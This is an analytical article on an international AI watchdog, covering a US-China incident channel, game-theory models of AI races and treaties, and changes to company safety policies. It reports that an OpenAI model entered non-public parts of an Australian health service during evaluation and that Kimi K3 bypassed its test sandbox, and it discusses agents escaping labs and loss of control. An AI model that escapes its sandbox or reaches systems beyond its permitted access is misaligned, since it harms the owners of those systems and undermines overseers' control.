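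Neither government has said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what the other side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. That risk is probably the strongest argument for having the channel.

Gong Ke's proposal that the two sides agree on which AI accidents to report would address this, but a case from June 2026 shows why such an agreement is difficult. During internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

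If a similar model had entered a Chinese service, the United States might not have thought the incident worth reporting. It had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, and a breach of a statistics website with no stolen records may not qualify. A Chinese official who found an American model inside a government system would probably disagree. Even honest governments could differ over which incidents to report, so they need to discuss the threshold before an accident.

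The United States and the Soviet Union settled a similar question. They set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. A possible nuclear explosion is much easier to recognise than a dangerous AI accident, but AI negotiators could start with a short list of clear cases, such as an AI agent that leaves its test environment and enters a computer system in the other country.

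The people who understand AI failures mostly work for companies and universities, not for the governments that handle crises, which Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". He suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, who could develop a more formal system later. This is a sensible and inexpensive first step. In China, though, a government contact would still depend on companies admitting their mistakes to the regulator that decides whether they can launch a product.

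Political quarrels could also close the channel when both sides need it. The two countries' armed forces have discussed safety at sea and in the air under an agreement signed in 1998. China suspended those meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. During the suspension, in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The military talks have continued twice a year since they resumed, but 20 months would be too long to wait during an AI incident that spread in hours.

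Even a perfectly working channel between Washington and Beijing would carry only what each government chose to admit. It would set no safety standards and test no models, and governments would use it only after something had gone wrong. It would also exclude other countries, including Australia, the victim of the OpenAI incident. The Indian Express column argues that India should seek a place in any system for reporting incidents, because harm that starts elsewhere will reach Indian users.

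The channel could still produce a definition of an AI accident that both powers accept, which a watchdog needs. Over time it would also provide some evidence of whether each country reports accidents honestly. If American security companies traced several serious break-ins to Chinese models and Beijing had reported none of them, other governments would learn not to rely on Beijing's reports, and China could learn the same about Washington's.

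### Where the other AI powers stand

Because so much of the computing power is in the United States and China, other governments' decisions matter less for what a watchdog would inspect. Those decisions mainly affect the supply of chips and expert testers, and where companies build data centres.

| Country | Signed the Call at launch? | Position on common rules | AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | Wants to broker a global agreement through the G20 | Google DeepMind's London headquarters; a strong testing institute |
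| France | No | Promotes its own Paris Call | Mistral, behind the American leaders |
| India | No | Endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026 | Large workforce; no developer near the frontier |
| Japan | No | Led the G7's voluntary code for AI developers in 2023 | Smaller models; important chip-making equipment |
| South Korea | No | Hosted the 2024 AI safety summit | Smaller models; most of the world's fast AI memory |
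| UAE | Yes | Supports exploring an international institution | Its own models; large data centres using American chips |
| Russia | No | Each state should choose its own controls | Domestic models, with few advanced chips |

Britain's absence is the most surprising, because it started the international AI safety summits at Bletchley and probably has the best government testing institute. Andy Burnham hasn't given a clear public reason. He may have wanted to keep his own proposal separate from a Nordic text, or to avoid a dispute with Washington before Britain takes over the G20 presidency. The G20 would at least bring the Americans and the Chinese together, but Burnham would first have to persuade Washington to drop its request that the group leave AI alone.

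France doesn't seem to object to common rules, since Macron launched his own text within two months. The dispute looks more like a contest over who writes the rules, and he could settle it by signing both texts. The British and French governments would also give up less than Washington by accepting inspection. Google DeepMind is an exception, because an American company owns its models. British inspectors could visit its London offices, but much of the hardware and many of the decisions are elsewhere, and the US government would want a say.

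India's conditions for joining are easier to guess. The Indian Express columnist, who advises on defence and technology policy, recommends that India join any open framework but make its support for oversight conditional on fair access to computing power and models. He also wants Indian testers to help design the tests. This isn't official policy, but many developing countries would probably ask for similar terms, since they would have little interest in a watchdog that only imposed duties.

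Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence and sell a lot of technology to China. Neither has explained its absence in any prominent statement, and both may have been waiting for Washington. South Korea's position matters because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the memory used in advanced AI chips, so a register that tracked chips from the factory would need their cooperation.

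The UAE is the signatory with the most to inspect. It has built its own models and is hosting very large data centres with American partners. This matters because a company can train a model on rented chips in a country where it has no office, a practice covered by the new American limits on renting chips abroad. If the UAE admitted inspectors, it would close one route around the rules. But it needs American permission to import the chips, so Washington could probably persuade it to refuse any inspection that American companies disliked.

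Russia is the least likely of the seven to accept a watchdog, and its government has said fairly plainly that it opposes one. Russian developers are far behind the leaders, so its refusal would do little harm at first. Its veto in the UN Security Council is a bigger problem, because Russia could use it to protect itself or China if a watchdog reported either country to the Council for a violation.

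### Would China follow if Washington moved first?

People who are hopeful about a watchdog often think the United States and other AI powers would accept the same rules, and some history supports them. China and the United States signed the nuclear test ban on the day it opened for signature in September 1996. They deposited their ratifications of the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day in April 1997, and they joined the Paris climate agreement together in September 2016. After the U.S. Senate refused to ratify the test ban, China didn't ratify it either.

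But in all of these cases, the two governments either both acted or both stopped, so the cases are weaker evidence of what China does when the United States goes first. In 2024, the United States joined the Seoul Statement and endorsed a blueprint for military AI, but China did neither. In 2025, China signed the Paris AI summit declaration and the United States didn't. None of these texts was binding, so the burden of inspection can't explain the refusals.

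The opposing view, that each government uses the other as its reason to wait, fits 2026 much better. Trump says China wants limits because it is behind, so he treats Chinese support for them as a trick. Gong, in complaining about vested interests, treats American support for a slowdown the same way. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but Chinese officials would cite an American lead as a reason to keep developing. Each argument is reasonable on its own, but together they could delay a watchdog for years.

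American refusal doesn't fully explain Beijing's inaction. China could publish an agenda for the dialogue or propose a definition of an AI accident on its own. It has done neither so far, though both would take little effort and would put Washington in an awkward position.

Testing models from both countries at the same time seems more promising than asking either country to go first. Each government could choose one commercial model its companies were about to release. Testers from both countries would then run the same agreed questions on both models at a neutral site and publish the results together. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, expects cooperation to start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and a joint test would be only slightly more ambitious. If one country proposed the test and the other refused, a refusal by Beijing would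 weaken the claim that China is only waiting for America, while a refusal by Washington would mean China's complaint about unequal treatment deserved more sympathy than it now gets in the United States.

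## What would a state gain by staying outside?

A state outside the watchdog could develop AI faster and more cheaply than the members while still sharing in the safety their restraint produced. But it would risk accidents at home, retaliation, and lost trade and influence. Staying out is the better choice for a government that expects little harm from unconstrained AI or doesn't trust its rivals to join, but a mistake if the expected harm is large and its rivals have already joined. A country that believes it is behind has more reason to stay out than the leader does, and some people in China's AI industry believe China is behind.

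### What an outsider gains and loses

Speed is the most obvious gain. If members held back every new model for three months of tests, an outsider three months behind could release an equally capable model on the same day. If members stopped development altogether, the outsider could overtake them.

An outsider would also save money. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) points out that following ethical rules takes extra time and money and can mean turning down profitable work, such as a defence contract for autonomous weapons.

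Governments may care more about the weapons than the savings. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, includes one in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous strike drones or deploy them quickly. If the minister deploys them quickly while a rival country limits its own, the minister's country gains a decisive edge in the air. The country is mid-sized, so this temptation isn't confined to the two superpowers.

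Two other gains are plausible but harder to predict. Developers might move work to a country with looser rules, which they could do without moving staff by renting chips there. Customers might also prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. Some would be ordinary businesses, but others would be criminals, and few governments would want to openly attract criminals.

The first losses from staying outside would be at home, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory in Hangzhou can break into Chinese networks as easily as foreign ones. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, and a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's chief executive, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". With that many models, there are many opportunities for accidents, and a watchdog's tests might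 prevent some of them.

Other governments could retaliate against an outsider by cutting off its supply of chips or, in an extreme case, by sabotaging a data centre. They could also restrict trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for an international organisation that would certify states and require certified states to limit their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would do very little harm to an outsider if the members were small markets, but a great deal if they included the United States and China. An outsider would also have no vote on the rules, although its companies might have to follow them to sell to members.

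Benefiting from the shared safety without contributing to it is the only one of these gains that is free riding in the strict sense, because it doesn't make the members worse off. An outsider that takes members' customers or overtakes their armed forces harms them and gives them a reason to leave too.

### A game between two states

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show how these gains and losses combine. Suppose two equally matched states, A and B, decide at the same time whether to join. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each state, with A's listed first.

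| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A stays out | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B joins, A gets 3 by joining and 4 by staying out. If B stays out, A gets 0 by joining and 1 by staying out. A does better outside whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore stay out and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by joining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a state that is certain its rival will join still does better outside.

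The payoffs so far don't include harm from accidents. We now subtract 2 from both states' payoffs whenever at least one of them is unconstrained, to represent the expected harm of an accident that would hurt everyone.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A stays out | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B joins, A now gets 3 by joining and only 2 by staying out, so it should join. If B stays out, A gets −2 by joining and −1 by staying out, so it should stay out too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt. Each state does best by matching the other, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both join and one where both stay out.

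How much trust a state needs before joining depends on the size of the harm, *h*. In these tables, staying out is always worth 1 more before the deduction, and joining saves a state from the harm only if the other state joins too. If the chance of that is *p*, joining is the better choice when *p* × *h* is more than 1. With a harm of 2, A should join if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to join. With a harm of 5, the threshold falls to 20%. With a harm below 1, A should stay out however likely B is to join.

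The harm is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose each state would lose 20 in a disaster. A government that puts the chance at 10% deducts 2 and would join alongside its rival. A government that puts it at 4% deducts 0.8, which leaves it with 3.2 outside and 3 inside, so it stays out. These two governments could agree about chips, spies and each other's intentions and still make opposite choices.

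The dispute over AI risk is therefore partly about which game states are playing. Someone who thinks advanced AI is an ordinary, profitable technology sees a prisoner's dilemma, and someone who expects developers to lose control of it sees a trust dilemma. One sceptical government is enough to cause a race, because if A fears AI but knows that B doesn't, A can predict that B will stay out, and A's best choice is then to stay out too.

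Different rules may also produce different games. *GT-HarmBench* treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. That seems about right, because a rule that keeps dangerous models off the internet burdens a developer fairly little, while a slowdown makes it give up the capability that rivals are competing for.

### How much safety will racing teams give up?

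*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, lets each competitor choose how careful to be, whereas the two-state game only lets a state join or stay out. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and the team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

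The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as planned. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If it does, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", *e*, towards the winner. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and with an enmity of 0 the teams don't mind who wins.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the safety level the teams have chosen. But the team also adds a risk of *ε* to the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1.

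The table uses the paper's formulas with *μ* set to 1, so the largest possible advantage in skill is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

| What teams know | Enmity | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
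| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

These percentages come from arbitrary inputs and don't predict anything, but the pattern is more useful. Hostility makes the race more dangerous. Extra competitors do too, except in some cases where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises later work with a similar finding, that dividing an industry's resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

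Teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay in front. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. An outsider just behind the members could therefore ruin their safety standards even if it never won, while one far behind would barely affect how careful they were.

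Having a watchdog publish how capable each country's AI models are looks unwise in this model, where the teams choose once, can't react to each other and can't sign agreements. But states that have an agreement need to know whether the others are keeping it, so publishing capabilities then looks much better.

### Why do small groups cooperate more easily?

LaCroix and Mohseni instead asked why AI researchers would follow the many ethics codes that nobody enforces. In their model, 100 people work in groups of up to 20. Each has some initial wealth and can give up part of it to follow a code. If enough of the group do so, everyone is safe. If too few do, everyone may lose part of their wealth, including those who followed the code. People sometimes copy others who are doing better, so successful strategies tend to spread.

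In an example group of ten, everyone starts with 100 and at least five must follow the code. Each follower gives up 10, whatever the outcome. If fewer than five follow the code, there is a 50% chance that everyone also loses the starting 100. Followers therefore end up with 90 if the group succeeds and an expected 40 if it fails, compared with 100 and 50 for the others. Ignoring the code leaves a member 10 better off unless exactly four others follow it. In that case, the member gets 90 by following it and an expected 50 by ignoring it.

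In a small group, each person has a good chance of deciding the outcome. In a very large group almost nobody does, and ignoring the code becomes the more successful strategy. LaCroix and Mohseni also found that cooperation spreads more easily when it requires less sacrifice, when a smaller share of the group needs to cooperate, and when people believe failure would be likely and damaging. In the model, people's choices depend on the danger they perceive rather than the actual danger.

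They applied this to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics while its experts were still drafting it. They advised starting with a few modest policies and letting each state fill in the details, but saw little reason to expect the recommendation to work better than the 84 existing sets of principles. China's continued police surveillance fits that forecast. Adopting the text required little of states, so many were likely to adopt it without really changing what they did.

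The model assumes that those who promise to cooperate do, so we can't learn much from it about inspection. LaCroix and Mohseni also suggest that overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them. That would be poor advice for anyone negotiating with Beijing, where the foreign ministry already complains about fear-mongering and an exaggerated warning could make officials discount later ones.

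### Treaties that must enforce themselves

No court can force a state to join a treaty or remain in one. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models to study what states would agree to under that limit. In both models, treaties improve very little on having no treaty when many countries share a resource.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) worked through one of his examples. Ten identical countries share a pollution problem. When one country cuts a unit of pollution, all ten benefit equally, but that country pays the whole cost. Each further unit costs more to cut than the last. Members choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group. Each outsider makes only the cuts that benefit it more than they cost it.

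| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A country deciding whether to join compares what it gets now with what it would get as the next member. The third country gets 4,600 either way, so it may as well join. The fourth would drop from 6,200 to 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty stops growing at three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

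A treaty with all ten members wouldn't last either. A country that left would go from 20,000 to 32,600. The other nine would respond by cutting 360 units each instead of 400, because their cuts would now benefit one fewer member. That reduction is too small to keep anyone in. They could threaten to stop cutting altogether, but nobody would believe them, because doing so would hurt them too.

Large coalitions tend to hold only when they achieve little. If cooperation would bring large gains, each member has to do much more than it would choose to do alone, so it avoids a lot of effort by leaving. If members promise only slightly more than they would have done anyway, leaving spares them almost nothing and everybody stays. A long list of members may just mean that the treaty requires little. *A Theory of International Co-operation* notes that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation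 depends on the problem, and that three is too many for some problems while 200 would be manageable for others.

FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* argues that the Montreal Protocol may fit the theory, though it seems like a counterexample because nearly every country joined and it imposed serious duties. An American government study in 1988 estimated that the protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. Acting alone would still have brought $1.4 trillion in benefits, so the United States had no reason to free ride, whatever other countries did. The protocol also restricted trade with outsiders, so its success has more than one explanation.

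Barrett's results are more encouraging when only two countries share the problem, since in his example both sign. Frontier AI is close to that case because so much of the computing power is in the United States and China. The two countries would be better off starting with a demanding agreement between themselves than with a watchdog for 190 states. The same reasoning explains why the Call, which demands little, was fairly easy to sign.

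But pollution differs from AI in two ways. Halving pollution roughly halves the damage, while a single uncontrolled model could undo the work of every careful country, so both outsiders and members gain less safety from other countries' restraint. Barrett's outsiders also enjoy cleaner air without competing with the members. An AI outsider would be both a free rider, as in Barrett's model, and a competitor, as in Armstrong's model of racing teams, and neither model covers both roles.

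### When would restraint pay?

Two papers from 2026 get closer to the AI case. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a trailing one, which each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at almost everything) or to pause. Racing is assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend on the size of the lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain the states are that anyone can build such a system, and how bad losing control would be. The paper describes four "worlds".

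| World | Leading state | Trailing state | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both think losing control would be far worse than losing the race |
| Trust | Pauses if the other does | Pauses if the other does | Both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader fears catastrophe more than defeat; the other sees a chance to overtake |
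| Preemption | Races | Races | Both fear defeat more than catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level |

The prisoner's dilemma falls under Preemption and the trust dilemma under Trust. The two-state game can also produce Safe Harmony if we assume that two unconstrained states are much more dangerous than one. If the second unconstrained state added more than 1 to the harm, a state would do better by joining even if its rival stayed out.

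Roussel and colleagues argue that the world is slowly moving towards restraint because more scientists and members of the public now fear losing control of AI. Their paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Their evidence on public fear comes from open letters and polls, but Xi Jinping and Donald Trump will decide based on their own fears, which may be quite different.

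*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors who can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate as safety research progresses. Whenever the more advanced competitor is above that threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, restraint is a stable outcome but racing is not. In between, either can happen, so one pair of competitors could race while another pair facing the same risk holds back.

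Under restraint in this model, the leader moves to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then waits, while whoever is behind keeps racing until it catches up. Once they are level, they pause together or advance only as fast as safety does. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Information therefore makes the race safer in this model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it makes the race less safe because their teams couldn't react to what they learned.

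The players are companies that maximise profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments would probably count deaths and unrest as well as lost profits, which should make them more cautious. They would also count military defeat, which would make them less cautious.

A state can also join and later leave. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a state would leave an agreement and restart the race when its better chance of winning outweighs the extra risk of catastrophe. An agreement that only checks behaviour leaves every member with its chips and staff, so a state could quit suddenly and be racing at full speed within days. A government considering membership has to worry about rivals that join, wait and then leave.

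### Could winning the race be a mistake?

All the numbers so far assume that an outsider benefits from getting ahead. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute this for superintelligence. They accept two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over all the others, and governments understand this and care above all about survival. They then argue that on those assumptions racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

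1. A rival that saw its nuclear deterrent about to become useless might attack the project before it was finished. A state could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it kept the project secret, or if the rivals thought they could still win.
2. A system strong enough to defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. A race makes this more likely, because it takes time and money away from research on control.
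3. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people running it enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman think that American democracy might not survive this.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer joint restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. In one of their examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider a Chinese success as bad as losing control. Leaders who care only about survival will build it, since 10% is less than 20%. But if inspections convinced them that the chance of China building one was below 10%, they would be safer holding back.

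The argument works well against those who say the stakes are too high for cooperation. The third danger would probably worry Beijing less than Washington, since the Communist Party has already concentrated power, although its leaders might still fear whoever ran the project. A government confident of both winning and keeping control could accept everything Katzke and Futerman say and race anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, which would affect both governments.

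The more serious limit is that most of the argument doesn't apply to a watchdog for frontier AI in general. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed, because the same systems serve armies and civilians. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to distinguish from other AI. But so far, the companies that talk about superintelligence are building it, if at all, by improving the general-purpose models they sell. An inspector would struggle to separate the commercial product from the dangerous project.

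### States are not single actors

Models that treat a country as one player leave out its internal disputes. In the United States, the heads of several AI companies have called for slower development, but the president has refused. In China, small factories kept making CFC-11 after the government had promised to end production. Some companies in a member state can act as if it had never joined, and its government may not know.

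A country's choice may also reflect who benefits and who is harmed. A company that releases a model early keeps the profit, while any damage falls mostly on other people. A city that wins a new data centre gets the jobs. Even if a government counts the full harm of an accident, its companies and officials may count almost none of it. The 3s and 4s in the tables are then wrong for the people who make many of the decisions.

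The race may also have more than two competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two equal competitors but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be racing too. These other competitors matter more as training gets cheaper. An agreement between Washington and Beijing looks stable in Barrett's example because only two countries are involved, and it would look much less stable if ten countries could build a frontier model.

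### A China that believes it is behind

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave an unusually clear account of how the side that is behind sees AI risk. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". Thorbecke, who quotes these remarks from Reuters, notes that Xu also acknowledged the need for balance. Xu wasn't speaking for the government, and he has an interest in faster development because his company sells AI chips.

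His reasoning is coherent, and a small change to the two-state game shows what it implies. Suppose an unconstrained leader causes an expected harm of 2 to both states, because its models are the most dangerous. If only the follower is unconstrained, the harm is 0.5. The leader's result is listed first.

| | Follower joins | Follower stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Leader joins | 3, 3 | −0.5, 3.5 |
| Leader stays out | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

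The follower does better outside whatever the leader does, but the leader does better inside, even if it joins alone, because its own models are the main danger. In the only stable outcome, the leader holds back while the follower races, which is the Subversion world. A leader that believed these numbers would restrain itself even as its lead shrank. The present American government evidently doesn't believe them, or values its lead much more highly, so neither state joins.

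Xu's position also fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the follower races even when both sides eventually show restraint. Chinese developers could speed up now, and Beijing could sincerely agree to a joint pause later. But the United States, as the leader, would have to wait for them to catch up, and Trump has said fairly plainly that he doesn't want to. Washington also can't tell whether a follower plans to stop once it catches up or to overtake.

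A follower would also gain less by waiting outside than it might hope. Gan models a follower six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas and methods that spread from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower has less and less to copy and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. These figures rest on assumptions for a scenario, partly borrowed from a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on American work. If they depend on it heavily, China would find it harder to catch up during an American pause than Americans fear.

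The weak point in Xu's argument is the assumption that models behind the frontier are safe. Fudenberg and Koh assume this too, since in their model only the most advanced system creates risk. But a less capable model with poor safeguards could still do serious damage. Kimi K3 bypassed its test sandbox, which suggests that the risks Xu expects later have already started to appear. Chinese developers could learn a lot about these risks by testing their current models.

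His argument also stops applying if China follows it and catches up. As Chinese models improve, the harm from leaving them unconstrained rises from 0.5 towards 2. Once it passes 1, the follower does better by joining if the leader has joined, and both states are back in a trust dilemma. They would also be nearly level by then, which is when Roussel and colleagues expect the temptation to race to be strongest. If Beijing meant to join eventually, it would get better terms and face less danger by negotiating before its models caught up.

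## Have outsiders already weakened the standards that others keep?

Outsiders have weakened some promises, but there is little proof that they have made anyone drop a safeguard already in use. Two leading American companies tie parts of their safety policies to what their rivals do, and one gave up a promise to pause partly because of competition. The rivals it had in mind were probably mostly American. China has mattered more because opponents of regulation in Washington cite it, and because it supplies free models that other countries' rules can't reach.

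No watchdog exists yet, so the nearest thing to an outsider today is a company or government that ignores a standard others keep. American companies and the US government do this about as often as their Chinese counterparts.

A company that wants to drop an expensive rule can also blame a rival that had no influence on the decision, and competition can cause a change that nobody attributes to it. The best evidence that competition weakened standards would be a company that dropped a working safeguard soon after a rival operated without it, and had no other motive. No case from 2025 or 2026 clearly fits.

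### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

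Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The difference between the two lists roughly shows what Anthropic thinks it can't do unless its rivals do it too. For models that could help a skilled team make a new kind of biological weapon, it wants the industry to have security good enough to stop most ordinary operations by the best state hackers. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses of its models.

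The policy also includes three promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no rival will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with a comparable model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
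| A rival has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover a close rival with weak safeguards, which is the case a watchdog would worry about. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (3.4, 8 July 2026) keeps the same three promises and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. That is a statement of intent, and it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken it.

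OpenAI added its own clause about rivals in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote. It set itself four conditions:

1. It would rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed.
2. It would publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment.
3. It would judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
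4. It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because a second dangerous model adds less risk once the rival has released the first. The second condition is the most useful, because OpenAI can't use the clause without announcing it unless it breaks its own policy. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any such adjustment.

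The same update changed the rules for release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium risk", and that the change split safety experts. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company release a model with "High" capabilities once it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It also requires safeguards during development for a "Critical" model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. The new version doesn't appear to be out yet, and it could narrow or widen the clause about rivals.

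### Was competition the cause?

Anthropic's account makes it hard to say that careless rivals caused the change. In version 3.0, it described a world in which responsible developers stop and reckless ones overtake them, then admitted that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of what it expected others to do. Game theory predicts this kind of reaction, but the change is better evidence of Anthropic's expectations than of anything an outsider did.

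Anthropic's leaders gave similar reasons in public. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The second reason is a complaint about governments, mainly the US government, since Anthropic is based in San Francisco.

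The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post about the new version, that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Anthropic had loosened other rules without blaming rivals. In October 2024 it extended the time between full safety assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand, arguing that the dangers it was guarding against didn't justify that level of protection. Both explanations are reasonable. But thorough testing and tight security slow a company down, so competition may have influenced these decisions, and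 outsiders can't tell from a changelog whether it did.

Under one part of the policy, outsiders make a standard stricter. For the most advanced models, Anthropic would base the industry's security requirements on the strongest plausible attackers outside "a credible industry-wide safety regime". Those inside would no longer count as threats to each other's models, though the assumption that they wouldn't steal from each other seems optimistic. If China stayed out of a watchdog, members would need enough security to keep out its best hackers. That burden might persuade some companies to give up on the standard, but those that kept it would be better protected.

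### Competition as an argument against regulation

The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties in August 2026 on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has since postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, as The National Law Review reported in July.

Competitiveness was certainly one motive for the delay. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy warned that the EU was falling behind the United States and China, and dozens of European companies asked for a delay the following year. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, and the European Commission's original proposal tied the start of the duties to when that support was ready. The Commission would hardly have needed such a link if it had only wanted to help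 European companies compete. Late standards would probably have forced some delay anyway, and worries about competitiveness made a long one easier to pass.

The postponed duties mostly concern how people use AI in areas like hiring and credit. Separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models had started to apply in 2025, so the delay is weak evidence that anyone has relaxed the rules on frontier AI. The US government also complained more loudly about the EU's digital rules than any other foreign government, including China's.

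In Washington the argument about China is more direct. Donald Trump has rejected calls to slow down, saying a slowdown would let China get ahead. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks has taken the same position and also thinks people exaggerate the existential risks of AI. That belief would give him a reason to oppose strict rules even if China had no AI industry.

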